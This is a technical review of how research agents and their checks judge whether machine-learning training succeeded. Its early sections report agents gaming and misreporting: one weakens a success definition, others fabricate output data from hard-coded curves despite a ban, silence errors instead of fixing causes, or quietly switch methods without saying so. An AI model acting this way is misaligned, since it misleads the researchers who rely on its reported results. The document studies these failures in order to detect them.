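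Hogan and colleagues consider silent evaluation errors rarer than crashes but more dangerous. They give no rate, and an exact one would be hard to get because they know only about the errors that an agent or a person noticed. The electricity experiments included several suspiciously low error scores, probably because information from the test period had leaked into the inputs. The system flagged these scores in its progress reports but did not remove them.

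Robotics experiments can also fail without producing an error. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a robot's control program never touched the target object in 1,280 attempts, though every attempt ended with a report of normal completion. In another case, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% because an agent had weakened the definition of success.

### Output files without the computation

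A script can finish without errors and report a file it never saved. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), which deals with machine learning for small devices, describes scripts that processed a dataset, printed a success message and gave the path of a new file that didn't exist. The system marked the step as done, and the next step crashed when it tried to open the file. A stricter check might also require the output files to exist, which would have prevented this, but a program can write those files without doing the work.

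Checking that an output file exists doesn't show whether its contents are invented. In several of Qiu and colleagues' physics tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then produced the output files from a simplified formula, fixed values or a hand-fitted curve instead of looking for the cause. The files had the right names and columns.

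In one task, the agent had to simulate a quantum system with a method that sweeps back and forth along a chain of particles, improving the solution with each sweep. Its code had all the expected parts, but the later sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures bypassed the simulation and used exponential decay curves with hard-coded constants. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

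The instructions had explicitly banned hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues think that agents gradually lose track of such early instructions during long sessions of writing and debugging code. In their evaluation, the best agent scored 92% for following the instructions and delivering what they asked for, but 21% for the accuracy of its data. The presence of the requested files can therefore be poor evidence that the data in them is accurate.

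Qiu and colleagues don't report how often agents fabricated results, and other estimates vary. Fei and colleagues found that invented results were rare in their 800 research attempts. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. These findings need not conflict, because the 80% figure also includes invalidated results.

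It can also be unclear what counts as fabrication. In one case from Fei and colleagues, an agent was combining published feeding trials and could not read the numbers in a table stored as an image. The tool it had used to fetch the page would not estimate them. The agent then reconstructed the missing averages from descriptions in the text and from baselines it assumed, and used these to calculate effect sizes with confidence intervals. The agent did perform the calculation, and it ran without errors, but some of the inputs were guesses.

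### What automatic repair does to the signal

Most research agents get the error message after a crash and try again. This makes the number of tries part of any success rate. If a fraction p of first attempts run, and each repair rescues a fraction r of those still failing, the fraction that run after k repairs is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)^k.

If 40% of programs run at the first attempt and each repair fixes 40% of those that still fail, 64% run after one repair and 78% after two. When a paper reports 78% without giving the number of repairs, readers can't tell whether the model usually writes working code at the first attempt or usually needs repairs.

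Repair may also change what a clean exit means. There are usually several ways to make an error message disappear, and only some of them remove the cause, but a repair loop that stops at the first clean exit accepts any of them. To repair the brain-scan program, for example, an agent could write the missing label-smoothing step itself, which would preserve the method. It could also delete the unsupported option, which is quicker, but the program would then train a different model from the one in the plan.

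Later rounds of repair tend to produce a larger share of silenced errors, because some causes are harder to fix than others, while almost any exception can be caught and ignored. If every repair had the same chance of fixing the cause and the same chance of only silencing the error, the mix would be the same in every round. Suppose 200 programs crash, half with an easy error and half with a hard one. Each repair has a 50% chance of fixing an easy cause, a 5% chance of fixing a hard one, and a 10% chance of only silencing either kind of error.

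| Repair round | Causes fixed | Errors silenced | Silenced, as a share of new clean exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 20 | 27% |
| 2 | 24 | 13 | 34% |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 52% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 58% |

The easy errors disappear early, so in later rounds the agent works mostly on errors whose cause it cannot find. By the fifth round, a new clean exit is more likely to come from a silenced error than from a real fix. How fast this happens depends on the invented percentages, but silenced errors account for a growing share of new clean exits whenever hard errors are as easy to silence as easy ones.

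The easiest fix for a SyntaxError or a NameError, such as adding a bracket or an import, is often the right one. These two errors together made up 18% of the crashes in *MLE-World*. Errors caused by missing files or columns are riskier to fix, because it is easy to substitute made-up data.

The experiment by Gu and colleagues partly tests this argument. Of the programs that GPT-4o mini wrote from scratch and that ran, 13% did worse than the reference allowed. Of the repaired programs that ran, 17% to 23% did, depending on the error information the model received. This fits the argument, but the difference is small and could be due to chance. Each program was also repaired only once, so the experiment cannot show whether later rounds of repair are worse.

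Other evidence shows that agents sometimes treat symptoms, but not how often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 bugs in ordinary software that needed only small fixes but that no agent had solved. In 10 of them, the best agents had patched a symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. Their patches passed tests that the agents had written themselves. The share is presumably lower for bugs in general, since no agent had solved any of these. Sun and colleagues describe agents in their own deployments that responded to an overly slow training run by assuming the method needed more time, when the code actually had a bug. The agents then switched to a simpler method without reporting it.

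The wording of a repair request may contribute to scripts that finish without errors but produce invalid results. Yu, Xuan and colleagues' *TINYSCIENTIST* (2025) forbids the agent, in its first prompt, to simulate results with random numbers or hard-code them. After a crash, it tells the agent to fix the script "so that it runs successfully" and fill in any missing parts, but doesn't repeat the ban. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), by contrast, includes a prompt that requires the agent to reproduce the failure and name its cause before editing anything. The same prompt forbids catching and ignoring exceptions or using default values to hide a bad computation.

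More repair can damage code that already works. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave agents 30 small programs to repair and made them keep revising even when a program was already correct. After one revision, 82.0% of the programs were correct. After two, 67.3% were, although 84.7% had been correct at some point. A loop that stops at the first clean exit avoids some of this damage. But if a correct training program hits its time limit, the loop will send it back for repair, and the agent may break it while trying to make it faster.

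## Why correct training often fails a test of steadily falling loss

The second usual criterion is a falling training loss. The methods section of the Medical AI Scientist paper uses the strict version, which requires every logged loss to be lower than the one before. A correct program is certain to pass this test under some conditions, but neural-network training rarely meets them.

### When the loss is certain to fall

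The guarantee applies to full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on all the training data at every update. Write f(w) for the loss at weights w, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. Suppose the loss is smooth with curvature at most L, so that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L·d. Then, as *Lectures on optimization* (2026) derives,

f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − η‖g‖² + ½Lη²‖g‖².

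The left side is the loss after one update, and f(w) is the loss before it. The term η‖g‖², where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient, is how far the loss would fall if the slope stayed the same throughout the step. The last term allows for changes in the slope and grows with the square of the learning rate. The last two terms add up to −η(1 − ηL/2)‖g‖², which is negative whenever η is below 2/L and the gradient isn't zero, so every update under those conditions lowers the loss.

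The guarantee doesn't hold for learning rates above 2/L. For example, the loss 10x² has a curvature of 20 everywhere, so the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.09, each update multiplies x by 1 − 0.09·20 = −0.8 and the loss by 0.64. With a rate of 0.11, each update multiplies x by −1.2 and the loss by 1.44, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum and lands farther from it each time.

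Even with a learning rate below the limit, the loss curve doesn't always start steep and steadily flatten. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025) proves that for learning rates between 1.75/L and 2/L, on some simple bowl-shaped functions, a later update lowers the loss by more than the one before it.

### Training at the edge of stability

Nobody knows L in advance for a neural network, and the curvature changes as the weights move. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness from batches. They tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. Once it passed 2/η, the weights began to swing back and forth along that direction, as x does in the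 example above.

On the simple function, these swings would grow forever. In the networks, however, the loss spiked and then kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

A small enough learning rate keeps the loss from rising, but it makes training much slower. In one image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable learning rate would have had to stay below about 0.0009, and training would have taken at least 16,622 updates. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 updates, using about one-fiftieth of the computing. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at every update to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which makes the loss fall each time. A fixed learning rate that often raised the loss clearly did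 better.

Damian and colleagues worked out in 2023 why the swings don't grow without limit, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) summarise the mechanism in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*. As the swings grow, they push the weights towards a flatter region. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to rise again. Liao and colleagues extended the theory to training on small random batches, where noise enlarges the swings and the sharpness settles below 2/η. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen and Damian (2024) derived an equation for the time-averaged path of the weights that accurately predicted long stretches of training. This smoothed path is quite regular, even though single updates often raise the loss.

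The original experiments used small networks, but similar behaviour occurs in language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) estimated the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. This measure takes only five or six extra evaluations of the loss, and it showed rising sharpness in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined language models of up to 787 million parameters and found that the edge of stability was common but not universal. It disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for example late in a run, or when the batches were too small.

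The rises in loss at the edge of stability are usually short. Averaging the loss over an epoch of several hundred updates may hide most of them, so they matter mainly for a check that uses the loss at every update.

### Batches, schedules and regularization

Most programs compute the gradient on a small random batch. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the inequality doesn't apply directly to this gradient, because the batch gradient only approximates the gradient on all the data. An update can therefore lower the loss on its own batch but raise it on the full dataset.

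The logged loss is noisy because it usually comes from the current batch, and some batches are harder than others. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 32 random examples has a standard deviation of 0.5/√32, or about 0.09, even if the weights don't change.

Many programs also vary the learning rate during the run. A common schedule raises it from near zero (the warmup), holds it steady, and then lowers it. The loss may barely move at the start of the warmup because the weight updates are tiny, and it often drops noticeably when the rate comes down at the end. Some schedules return to a high learning rate several times, and the loss usually jumps each time, as expected.

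Regularization, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, adds further noise. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each update, and data augmentation crops, flips or recolours the images at random. The same photograph can then have a different loss each time the network processes it.

Another form of regularization adds a penalty, often for large weights, so that training minimises the prediction error plus the penalty. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) sets out this objective. Many programs log only the prediction error. If an update reduces the penalty by 0.03 and increases the error by 0.01, the objective falls by 0.02, as it should, but the logged loss goes up.

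### How often a noisy curve passes

A simple model gives an idea of how often noise alone would fail a correct run. Suppose the underlying loss falls by δ every epoch, and each logged value also contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two neighbouring values has mean δ and standard deviation σ√2, because both values are noisy. One comparison therefore shows a fall with probability

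Φ(δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If δ = σ, this probability is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. A run of 20 epochs has 19 comparisons, and 0.76 to the power of 19 is about 0.5%. The strict test would reject at least 199 of 200 such runs, even though the loss falls by 19σ in total and the trend would be obvious in a plot. If δ = 3σ, each comparison shows a fall with probability 0.983, and the probability that all 19 do is at most 72%.

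These figures are upper bounds because multiplying treats the comparisons as independent, while neighbouring comparisons share a value. If the loss in epoch 5 happens to be low, a fall from epoch 4 to 5 is more likely and a fall from epoch 5 to 6 is less likely. For δ = σ, the chance of a fall right after another fall is 0.71 instead of 0.76. With no trend, three random values can come in six equally likely orders, only one of which falls throughout, so the chance of two falls in a row is 1/6, whereas multiplying gives 1/4. For δ = 3σ, the bound is nearly exact because rises are rare.

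Real loss curves also flatten, which the model leaves out. In the Calvin University digit notebook, the training loss fell by about 0.18 per epoch over the first ten epochs and by about 0.0006 per epoch over the last 69. Noise too small to matter at the start could easily make the loss rise later, so a correct program becomes more likely to fail the strict test the longer it trains.

The verdict also depends on how the program logs the loss. The next table applies the model to a single run with δ = σ and 20 epochs of 25 batches each. It assumes that each epoch's value is the average over its batches and that noise is independent across batches.

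| What the log contains | Logged values | Chance that one comparison shows a fall | Chance that all do, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every batch | 500 | 0.502 | practically 0 |
| The average of each epoch | 20 | 0.76 | 0.5% |
| Every third epoch | 7 | 0.983 | 90% |
| Averages of two epochs | 10 | 0.977 | 81% |
| Averages of four epochs | 5 | practically 1 | practically 100% |

The training is the same in every row. Logging less often helps a run pass the test because the loss has more time to fall between logged values, and averaging helps by reducing the noise. A published rate of runs with "monotonically decreasing" loss is therefore hard to interpret without the logging interval and the smoothing rule.

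Using a moving average also makes the test easier to pass. Each epoch, a five-epoch moving average adds the newest loss and drops the one from five epochs earlier, so it falls exactly when the newest loss is lower than the one dropped. Requiring the average to fall every time therefore means requiring each loss to be lower than the loss five epochs before it. With δ = σ, a run would pass this test more than 99% of the time.

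### Losses that are not meant to fall

In some methods, such as policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the loss would not fall steadily even without noise. Developers use policy-gradient methods to train language models on tasks such as mathematics. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and the update makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, generates several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage A, which is its reward minus the group's average. Many versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the simplest form, the loss is minus the average of r·A, where r is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it.

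Suppose the model writes four answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Before the first update on these answers every r is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage, which is zero. Later in training, the model gets three of four right. The advantages are now 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, and the loss is zero again. The gradient is nonzero in both cases because changing the weights changes each r, so the model can keep learning. In practice the logged loss differs somewhat from zero, since programs make several updates on the same answers and add other terms to the loss, but it still doesn't measure how good the model is.

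The average reward is a more natural measure to watch than the loss, and it should rise, but it can also mislead. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book opens with a troubleshooting chart of eight symptoms, such as a reward stuck at zero or a rising reward with falling evaluation scores, and none of them concerns the loss.

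In adversarial training, a loss can rise because training is going well. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each network's progress makes the other's task harder. Early on, the generated images are crude and the discriminator's cross-entropy loss can be close to zero. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than chance, that loss rises to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A discriminator loss that falls steadily to zero is usually a bad sign, because it means the discriminator can easily distinguish the generated images from real ones.

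Adversarial training can also mean making a classifier robust by altering each training image to raise the current network's loss. The loss may well fall over the whole run, but it will probably jump if the program strengthens the alterations partway through.

### Predicting failure from the curve

Even if small rises in the loss are normal, a sudden rise could still be a useful warning. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested this in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, a study of whether language models can forecast training runs. The main benchmark has 682 real language-model training runs. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect.

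Loss curves were fairly predictable. The best language model scored 0.66 on them, and the best curve-fitting method, which uses only the numbers, scored 0.62. On reward curves, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Knowing the settings helped mainly where the early curve was misleading. In pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the visible part of the curve, Claude Opus 5's errors were 36% smaller when it also had the run's settings, description and code. In the other pretraining runs, the extra information made its errors 32% larger.

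For the test of failure prediction, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as failed if its metrics showed one of four things:

- a blow-up in KL divergence, which in reinforcement learning usually measures how far the model has moved from the one it started as
- a collapse of the reward
- a jump in the loss from which the run didn't recover
- values that were infinite or not a number

They found 358 such runs. In 171 of them, the failure came after at least 14% of the planned training and the log had enough data. They drew 100 of these and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source, for a total of 300 runs.

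Each monitor checked a run at up to four points, using only what the program had logged so far, and could raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues used runs from other sources to set the alarm thresholds, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught in advance |
|---|---|
| Spike in the loss | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5, with settings and code | 29% |
| Rule based on the size of the gradient | 30% |
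| Logistic regression | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with settings and code | 36% |
| Boosted decision trees on statistics of the curve | 41% |

The loss-spike alarm caught only 17% of the failures (95% interval 10% to 25%), about as many as a monitor would catch by flagging a fifth of all runs at random. One reason is that healthy runs have spikes too. Another is probably that many failures were blow-ups in KL divergence or collapses of the reward, which need not begin with a loss spike. A threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues had used KL divergence to label 38 of the 100 failures.

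Even with the boosted trees, stopping runs at an alarm cut off on average 17% of the planned training per healthy run, while saving 20% per failed run. Counting only training time, this would save more than it lost only if more than about 46% of all runs were going to fail.

Warnings were somewhat better just before the failure. When the monitors' logs stopped short of the failure by 2% of the planned training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each ranked a failing run as higher risk than a healthy one 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the logs stopped 10% short, the rates fell to 61% and 67%, respectively.

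All four kinds of failure are visible in the metrics, so a run with a silent fault and a smooth curve would have counted as healthy. The experiment also concerned predictions made during a run, whereas a success check usually has the whole curve and can use it to determine whether the loss recovered from a jump. The strict test does not use this information, since it rejects a run for even a brief rise.

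### Looser tests

Checks based on the trend of the whole curve tolerate noise much better. The simplest is whether the last loss is lower than the first. Another is whether a straight line fitted to the losses slopes down. The looser of Wu and colleagues' two definitions is presumably a check of this kind.

We can use the noise model to compare these tests on a harder case, a 20-epoch run whose loss falls by only 0.1σ per epoch. The second column gives the pass rate for a run in which the model learns nothing and the logged loss is only noise around a constant.

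| Test | Flat run passes | Slowly improving run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every value is lower than the one before | practically never | practically never |
| The last value is lower than the first | 50% | 91% |
| The last value is lower than the first by more than 2.33σ | 5% | 38% |
| The average of the last five is lower than that of the first five by more than 1.04σ | 5% | 77% |
| The fitted slope is more than 1.645 standard errors below zero | 5% | 82% |

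A test that only requires the last loss to be lower than the first accepts half of the flat runs. Requiring a minimum drop fixes this, but the test then misses most of the slowly improving runs because it uses only two of the 20 values. Fitting a slope to all 20 works best. Comparing the average of the first five values with the average of the last five works nearly as well, and it doesn't assume that the loss follows a straight line, which real curves rarely do.

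All of these looser tests can accept a run that learned at first and then went wrong. Losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 would pass because the last is less than half the first and the fitted line slopes down, even though the loss has been rising since the fifth value. Also requiring the final loss to be close to the lowest one reached would reject this run, but still accept one whose loss spiked and then recovered. The allowed gap depends on the noise, which a program can estimate from the differences between neighbouring values late in the run.

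A check can also use more than the loss. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, built a tool that tests properties of the program before, during and after training. It detected unstable training more accurately than the rules of Amazon's SageMaker Debugger did when applied to the training logs.

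## Why the loss can fall when training is wrong

A faulty run can have as smooth a loss curve as a correct one. The training loss measures how well the model fits the targets the program computes, so it can fall even when those are not the targets the user intended.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on random labels. They started with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and kept the new labels fixed from epoch to epoch. They used the same network, learning rate and other settings as with the true labels. They then repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

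| Data and network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception network | True | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception network | Random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the network fitted every random label, but its test accuracy was at chance level. On ImageNet, the larger network memorised random labels for more than 1.2 million pictures. The loss took longer to start falling with random labels than with the true labels, but then it fell quickly, and training took at most a few times as long. Someone who saw only the random-label loss curve would have no reason to think training was slow.

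Partial corruption was just as hard to detect from the training loss. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the training labels, the network still fitted all of them, while the test error rose steadily with the share randomised. Networks could even fit images made of pure noise.

Memorizing takes repetition, however, so a language model that reads each text only once can't lower its loss that way. In such a run, a falling loss shows that the targets follow some pattern that carries over to new text, though it may be the wrong pattern. Regularization can also hinder memorizing. One of the networks, AlexNet, failed to converge on random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay, which keeps weights small.

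### What an update lowers

Most programs minimise an average of this form:

L(w) = Σ mᵢ·ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ) / Σ mᵢ

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its target, f is the model with weights w, and ℓ is the loss on one example, such as cross-entropy. The factor mᵢ is 1 if the example counts and 0 if it doesn't. The program computes x, y and m from the raw data. If any of them is wrong, L becomes a different function, and training lowers that function just as reliably.

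The fault can also be in the update. Suppose the program changes the weights by −η·u, where u should equal the gradient g. For a small learning rate η, the loss changes by about −η·(g·u), where g·u is the sum of gⱼ·uⱼ over all weights. If a fault multiplies each gradient entry gⱼ by a factor cⱼ, this sum becomes Σ cⱼgⱼ². The loss still falls as long as no factor is negative and at least one nonzero gradient entry has a positive factor.

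If two weights have gradients 3 and 4 and the learning rate is 0.001, the correct update lowers the loss by about 0.025. If a fault keeps the second weight from moving, the loss still falls by 0.009. If a fault multiplies the first gradient by 8, the loss falls by 0.088, more than with the correct update.

### Wrong labels and tokens

Some label faults can't be seen in the loss curve. For example, a program that grades retinal photographs might read the five grades in reverse order, so that 0 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 0. The five outputs of an untrained network are interchangeable, so on average the loss curve would be the same as with the right labels. If the same code reads the test data, the test accuracy would be just as good, even though in a clinic the network would report the healthiest eyes as the most diseased.

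A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence. To train on conversations, a program turns each one into a sequence of tokens, using a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Each model has its own template, and training software may reproduce it with small errors. The model then learns to continue text in a format that it will never receive in use. The loss still falls as usual, because the rest of the conversation is intact.

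The model may receive the wrong inputs even when the tokens are right. It first looks up each token's embedding, which is that token's own list of numbers. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced a bug in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models on many GPUs. The framework picked the wrong embeddings for some tokens when it split the model across GPUs.

The faulty program's loss curve stayed close to that of a correct program running on a single GPU for thousands of updates, and it took more than 4,000 before the two were 3% apart. Training the correct version for that long took 6 hours and 40 minutes. Comparing the two programs' internal values exposed the bug after one update, in 54 seconds. Engineers often treat a gap of a few per cent in the loss as a sign of a bug, but they have to choose the threshold by intuition. A success check that sees only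 the faulty run's falling loss curve cannot measure this gap.

### A wrong loss mask

A language model trained on conversations should usually learn to write the assistant's replies and not the user's questions. The program therefore keeps a loss mask, the list of factors m in the formula above, with a 1 for each token of a reply and a 0 for every other token.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. While checking GLM-5.3-Flash, the system found a mask that left out the token that ends each reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, the average loss on the first 199 is 1.00, and the loss on the last is 3.0. The correct average is 1.01, and the faulty program logs 1.00. Nobody would notice this difference in a plot. A held-out loss would look equally normal if the program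 used the same mask to compute it.

A mask can also be empty, as Verma describes for Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models. TRL, a library for training language models, finds the assistant's replies by certain markers in the template, and Qwen3.5's template doesn't have them. Depending on the version, TRL either stops with an error or returns a mask of zeros and continues. Verma warns that the loss curve can still look plausible, which is surprising because an average over no tokens is 0/0. A program would log that as NaN or, with a safeguard against dividing by zero, as a constant zero. A test for a falling loss should catch both unless the program adds another term to the loss.

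The opposite mistake, applying no mask, is harder to detect because the loss still falls. The model also trains on the user's questions, the system's instructions and the output of tools, all of which contain patterns it can learn. But it then learns to invent tool results as well as to ask for them. Verma's remedy is to have the program check before training that the mask covers at least one token and excludes the tool results.

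### Wrong gradients

The loss can be exactly right while the gradient is wrong. In another case from Wen and colleagues, some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their correct gradient. The framework split each layer across eight GPUs, each of which computed part of the gradient. The framework correctly summed the eight parts and gave every GPU the total, but then it summed the eight identical totals.

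With plain gradient descent, those weights would have had eight times the intended learning rate. Most language-model programs use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a constant factor of 8 largely cancels out. The factor can still do harm if the program limits the total size of the gradient, as many do, because the inflated entries then make up more of the allowed total and every other update becomes smaller.

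A bug may also drop part of the gradient. If a batch is too large for the GPU's memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds these up before it updates the weights. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a bug in DeepSpeed, another popular training framework. When the user moved the optimizer to the CPU to save memory, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached it. With eight micro-batches, the program would compute gradients for the whole batch but update the weights using only an eighth of it. The loss would still fall, because the gradient from an eighth of a batch usually moves the weights in roughly the right direction.

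The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024, and the paper appeared in April 2026. In the meantime, the bug affected several published papers that had compared new training methods with ordinary fine-tuning and found the new methods better. The new methods ran on software without the bug, while some of the fine-tuning baselines used DeepSpeed. After fixing the bug, the paper's team found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did better than the new methods. They confirmed the fix by showing that the loss and gradient size now matched those from two other optimizer implementations.

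In reinforcement learning, the gradient depends on extra factors that a program can get wrong. Many GRPO programs add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model and correct this penalty with a separate probability ratio for each token. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL that replaced these ratios with their average over the whole answer. If three tokens have ratios of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the average is 1.0, so no token's penalty is corrected. Bajaj reports that the loss and reward looked normal in affected runs, and that a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with the DeepSeek-V3 specification.

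Bajaj doesn't compare affected runs with corrected ones, so the size of the damage is unclear. The bug probably affected fewer runs than Bajaj suggests, because it occurred only under a setting that uses one ratio per answer for the main part of the loss. For the method that introduced this setting, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends switching the penalty off, and the bug doesn't affect runs without a penalty.

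Verma describes a second TRL bug that occurs under the same setting. The program had one loss value per answer and a mask with one entry per token. PyTorch copied the single loss value to every token, which multiplied each answer's advantage by its length. An answer of 1,000 tokens then counted ten times as much as one of 100. PyTorch raised no error because copying a value this way is normal behaviour and often what a programmer wants.

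### Updates that rounding erases

A program can compute the right gradient and still fail to change the weights. To save memory, many programs store weights in bf16, a number format with 16 bits instead of the usual 32. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the spacing is

(1/64)/128 ≈ 0.00012.

The nearest values a weight can take there are about 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. Suppose the weight is 0.02002 and the optimizer subtracts 0.000005. The exact result is 0.020015, which rounds back to 0.02002, so the weight doesn't move. The next update is rounded away too. After 1,000 such updates in one direction, the weight should have moved by 0.005, a quarter of its value, but it hasn't moved at all.

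The standard fix is to keep a second copy of the weights in fp32, the 32-bit format, and apply the updates to that copy. Near 0.02, fp32 values are about 0.000000002 apart, so small updates add up. After 13 of them, the total exceeds half the bf16 spacing, and the bf16 copy moves by one step.

*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) states that rounding erases every update smaller than |w|/512, where |w| is the size of the weight, and for some weights erases updates of up to |w|/256. Adam's updates are usually no larger than about the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.000005, weights with |w| above about 0.0026 usually don't change.

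Measurements agree with the rule:

- Wen and colleagues found that 92% of the sampled weights that an update should have changed kept their value at this learning rate. The loss looked normal.
- In *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), 93% of the weights of a small language model were identical to the last bit after 40 updates at the same rate. None larger than 0.003 had moved. At a tenth of the rate, 99% were identical.
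- The paper on VLA models, which control robots, measured losses of 96.7% to 99.7% of updates in one model at a learning rate of 0.000025. In a different model with an fp32 copy, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed the same in any one update.

The loss still falls because the smallest weights still move. In the 40-update test, the 7% of weights that changed produced half of the total movement the model would have had with an fp32 copy. Rounding can affect weight decay more. In some robot-training libraries, weight decay multiplies every weight by a factor so close to 1 that rounding undoes the change for large and small weights alike, so turning it on has no effect.

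However, counting unchanged weights is not a safe test for this fault. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) trained a model correctly, with an fp32 copy of the weights, and compared the bf16 weights before and after each update. More than 99.4% were unchanged, because the updates were accumulating in the fp32 copy and would show up in the bf16 weights later. A check of the bf16 weights alone would have rejected this correct run.

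### Comparing each part with a reference

Wen and colleagues built Plumbline on the assumption that the loss curve can't reveal such faults. Plumbline compares each part of a training run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The reference may be the model's official release files, a formula with a known result, or a separate calculation in higher precision. Where only one output is correct, as with the tokens of a conversation, the code under test has to match it exactly.

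Gradients need some tolerance, because two correct programs round differently. Plumbline therefore runs one training step on fixed examples, using the first few layers of the released model. It compares the gradient g with a reference gradient from the model's own published code, which runs on a CPU in fp32. For each group of weights, such as those of the attention layers, it computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

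where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. It also measures two noise floors. F₁ is the value of s between two runs of the unchanged training recipe, and F₂ is its value between a bf16 and an fp32 run of the reference. A group fails if

s > 4·max(F₁, F₂).

Suppose F₁ is 0.01 and F₂ is 0.02, so the limit is 0.08. If the program multiplies every gradient in the group by 8, s is 7. If it drops every gradient, s is 1. The group fails by a wide margin in both cases. But if the program multiplies only some weights' gradients by 8, and those weights contribute 1% of the size of the group's gradient, s is about 0.07, and the group passes.

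The factor of 4 comes close to rejecting correct programs. In tests with three models on three frameworks, s reached 3.44 times the larger noise floor in runs with no known defect. In steps that failed because of a known defect, it was at least 4.35 times the floor. The 4.35 figure covers only defects that the check caught, so it doesn't show how many the check missed.

Plumbline also trains whole models. It first runs the published recipe on a small dataset and then trains for 100 steps on each of three kinds of text: general chat, step-by-step reasoning and questions about long documents. A run passes these convergence checks if it followed its recipe and trained stably to the end. Research agents use similar checks to decide whether a run succeeded.

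In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of five newly released models and three training frameworks. A coding agent ran the checks, and a person confirmed each problem. They found 61 problems, including 32 silent ones, in which the loss still fell.

| Where the problem lay | All | Silent | Silent, first found by a reference | Silent, first found by reading code | Silent, first found by a whole run |
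|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss mask | 12 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers, under some settings | 14 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Particular text lengths | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
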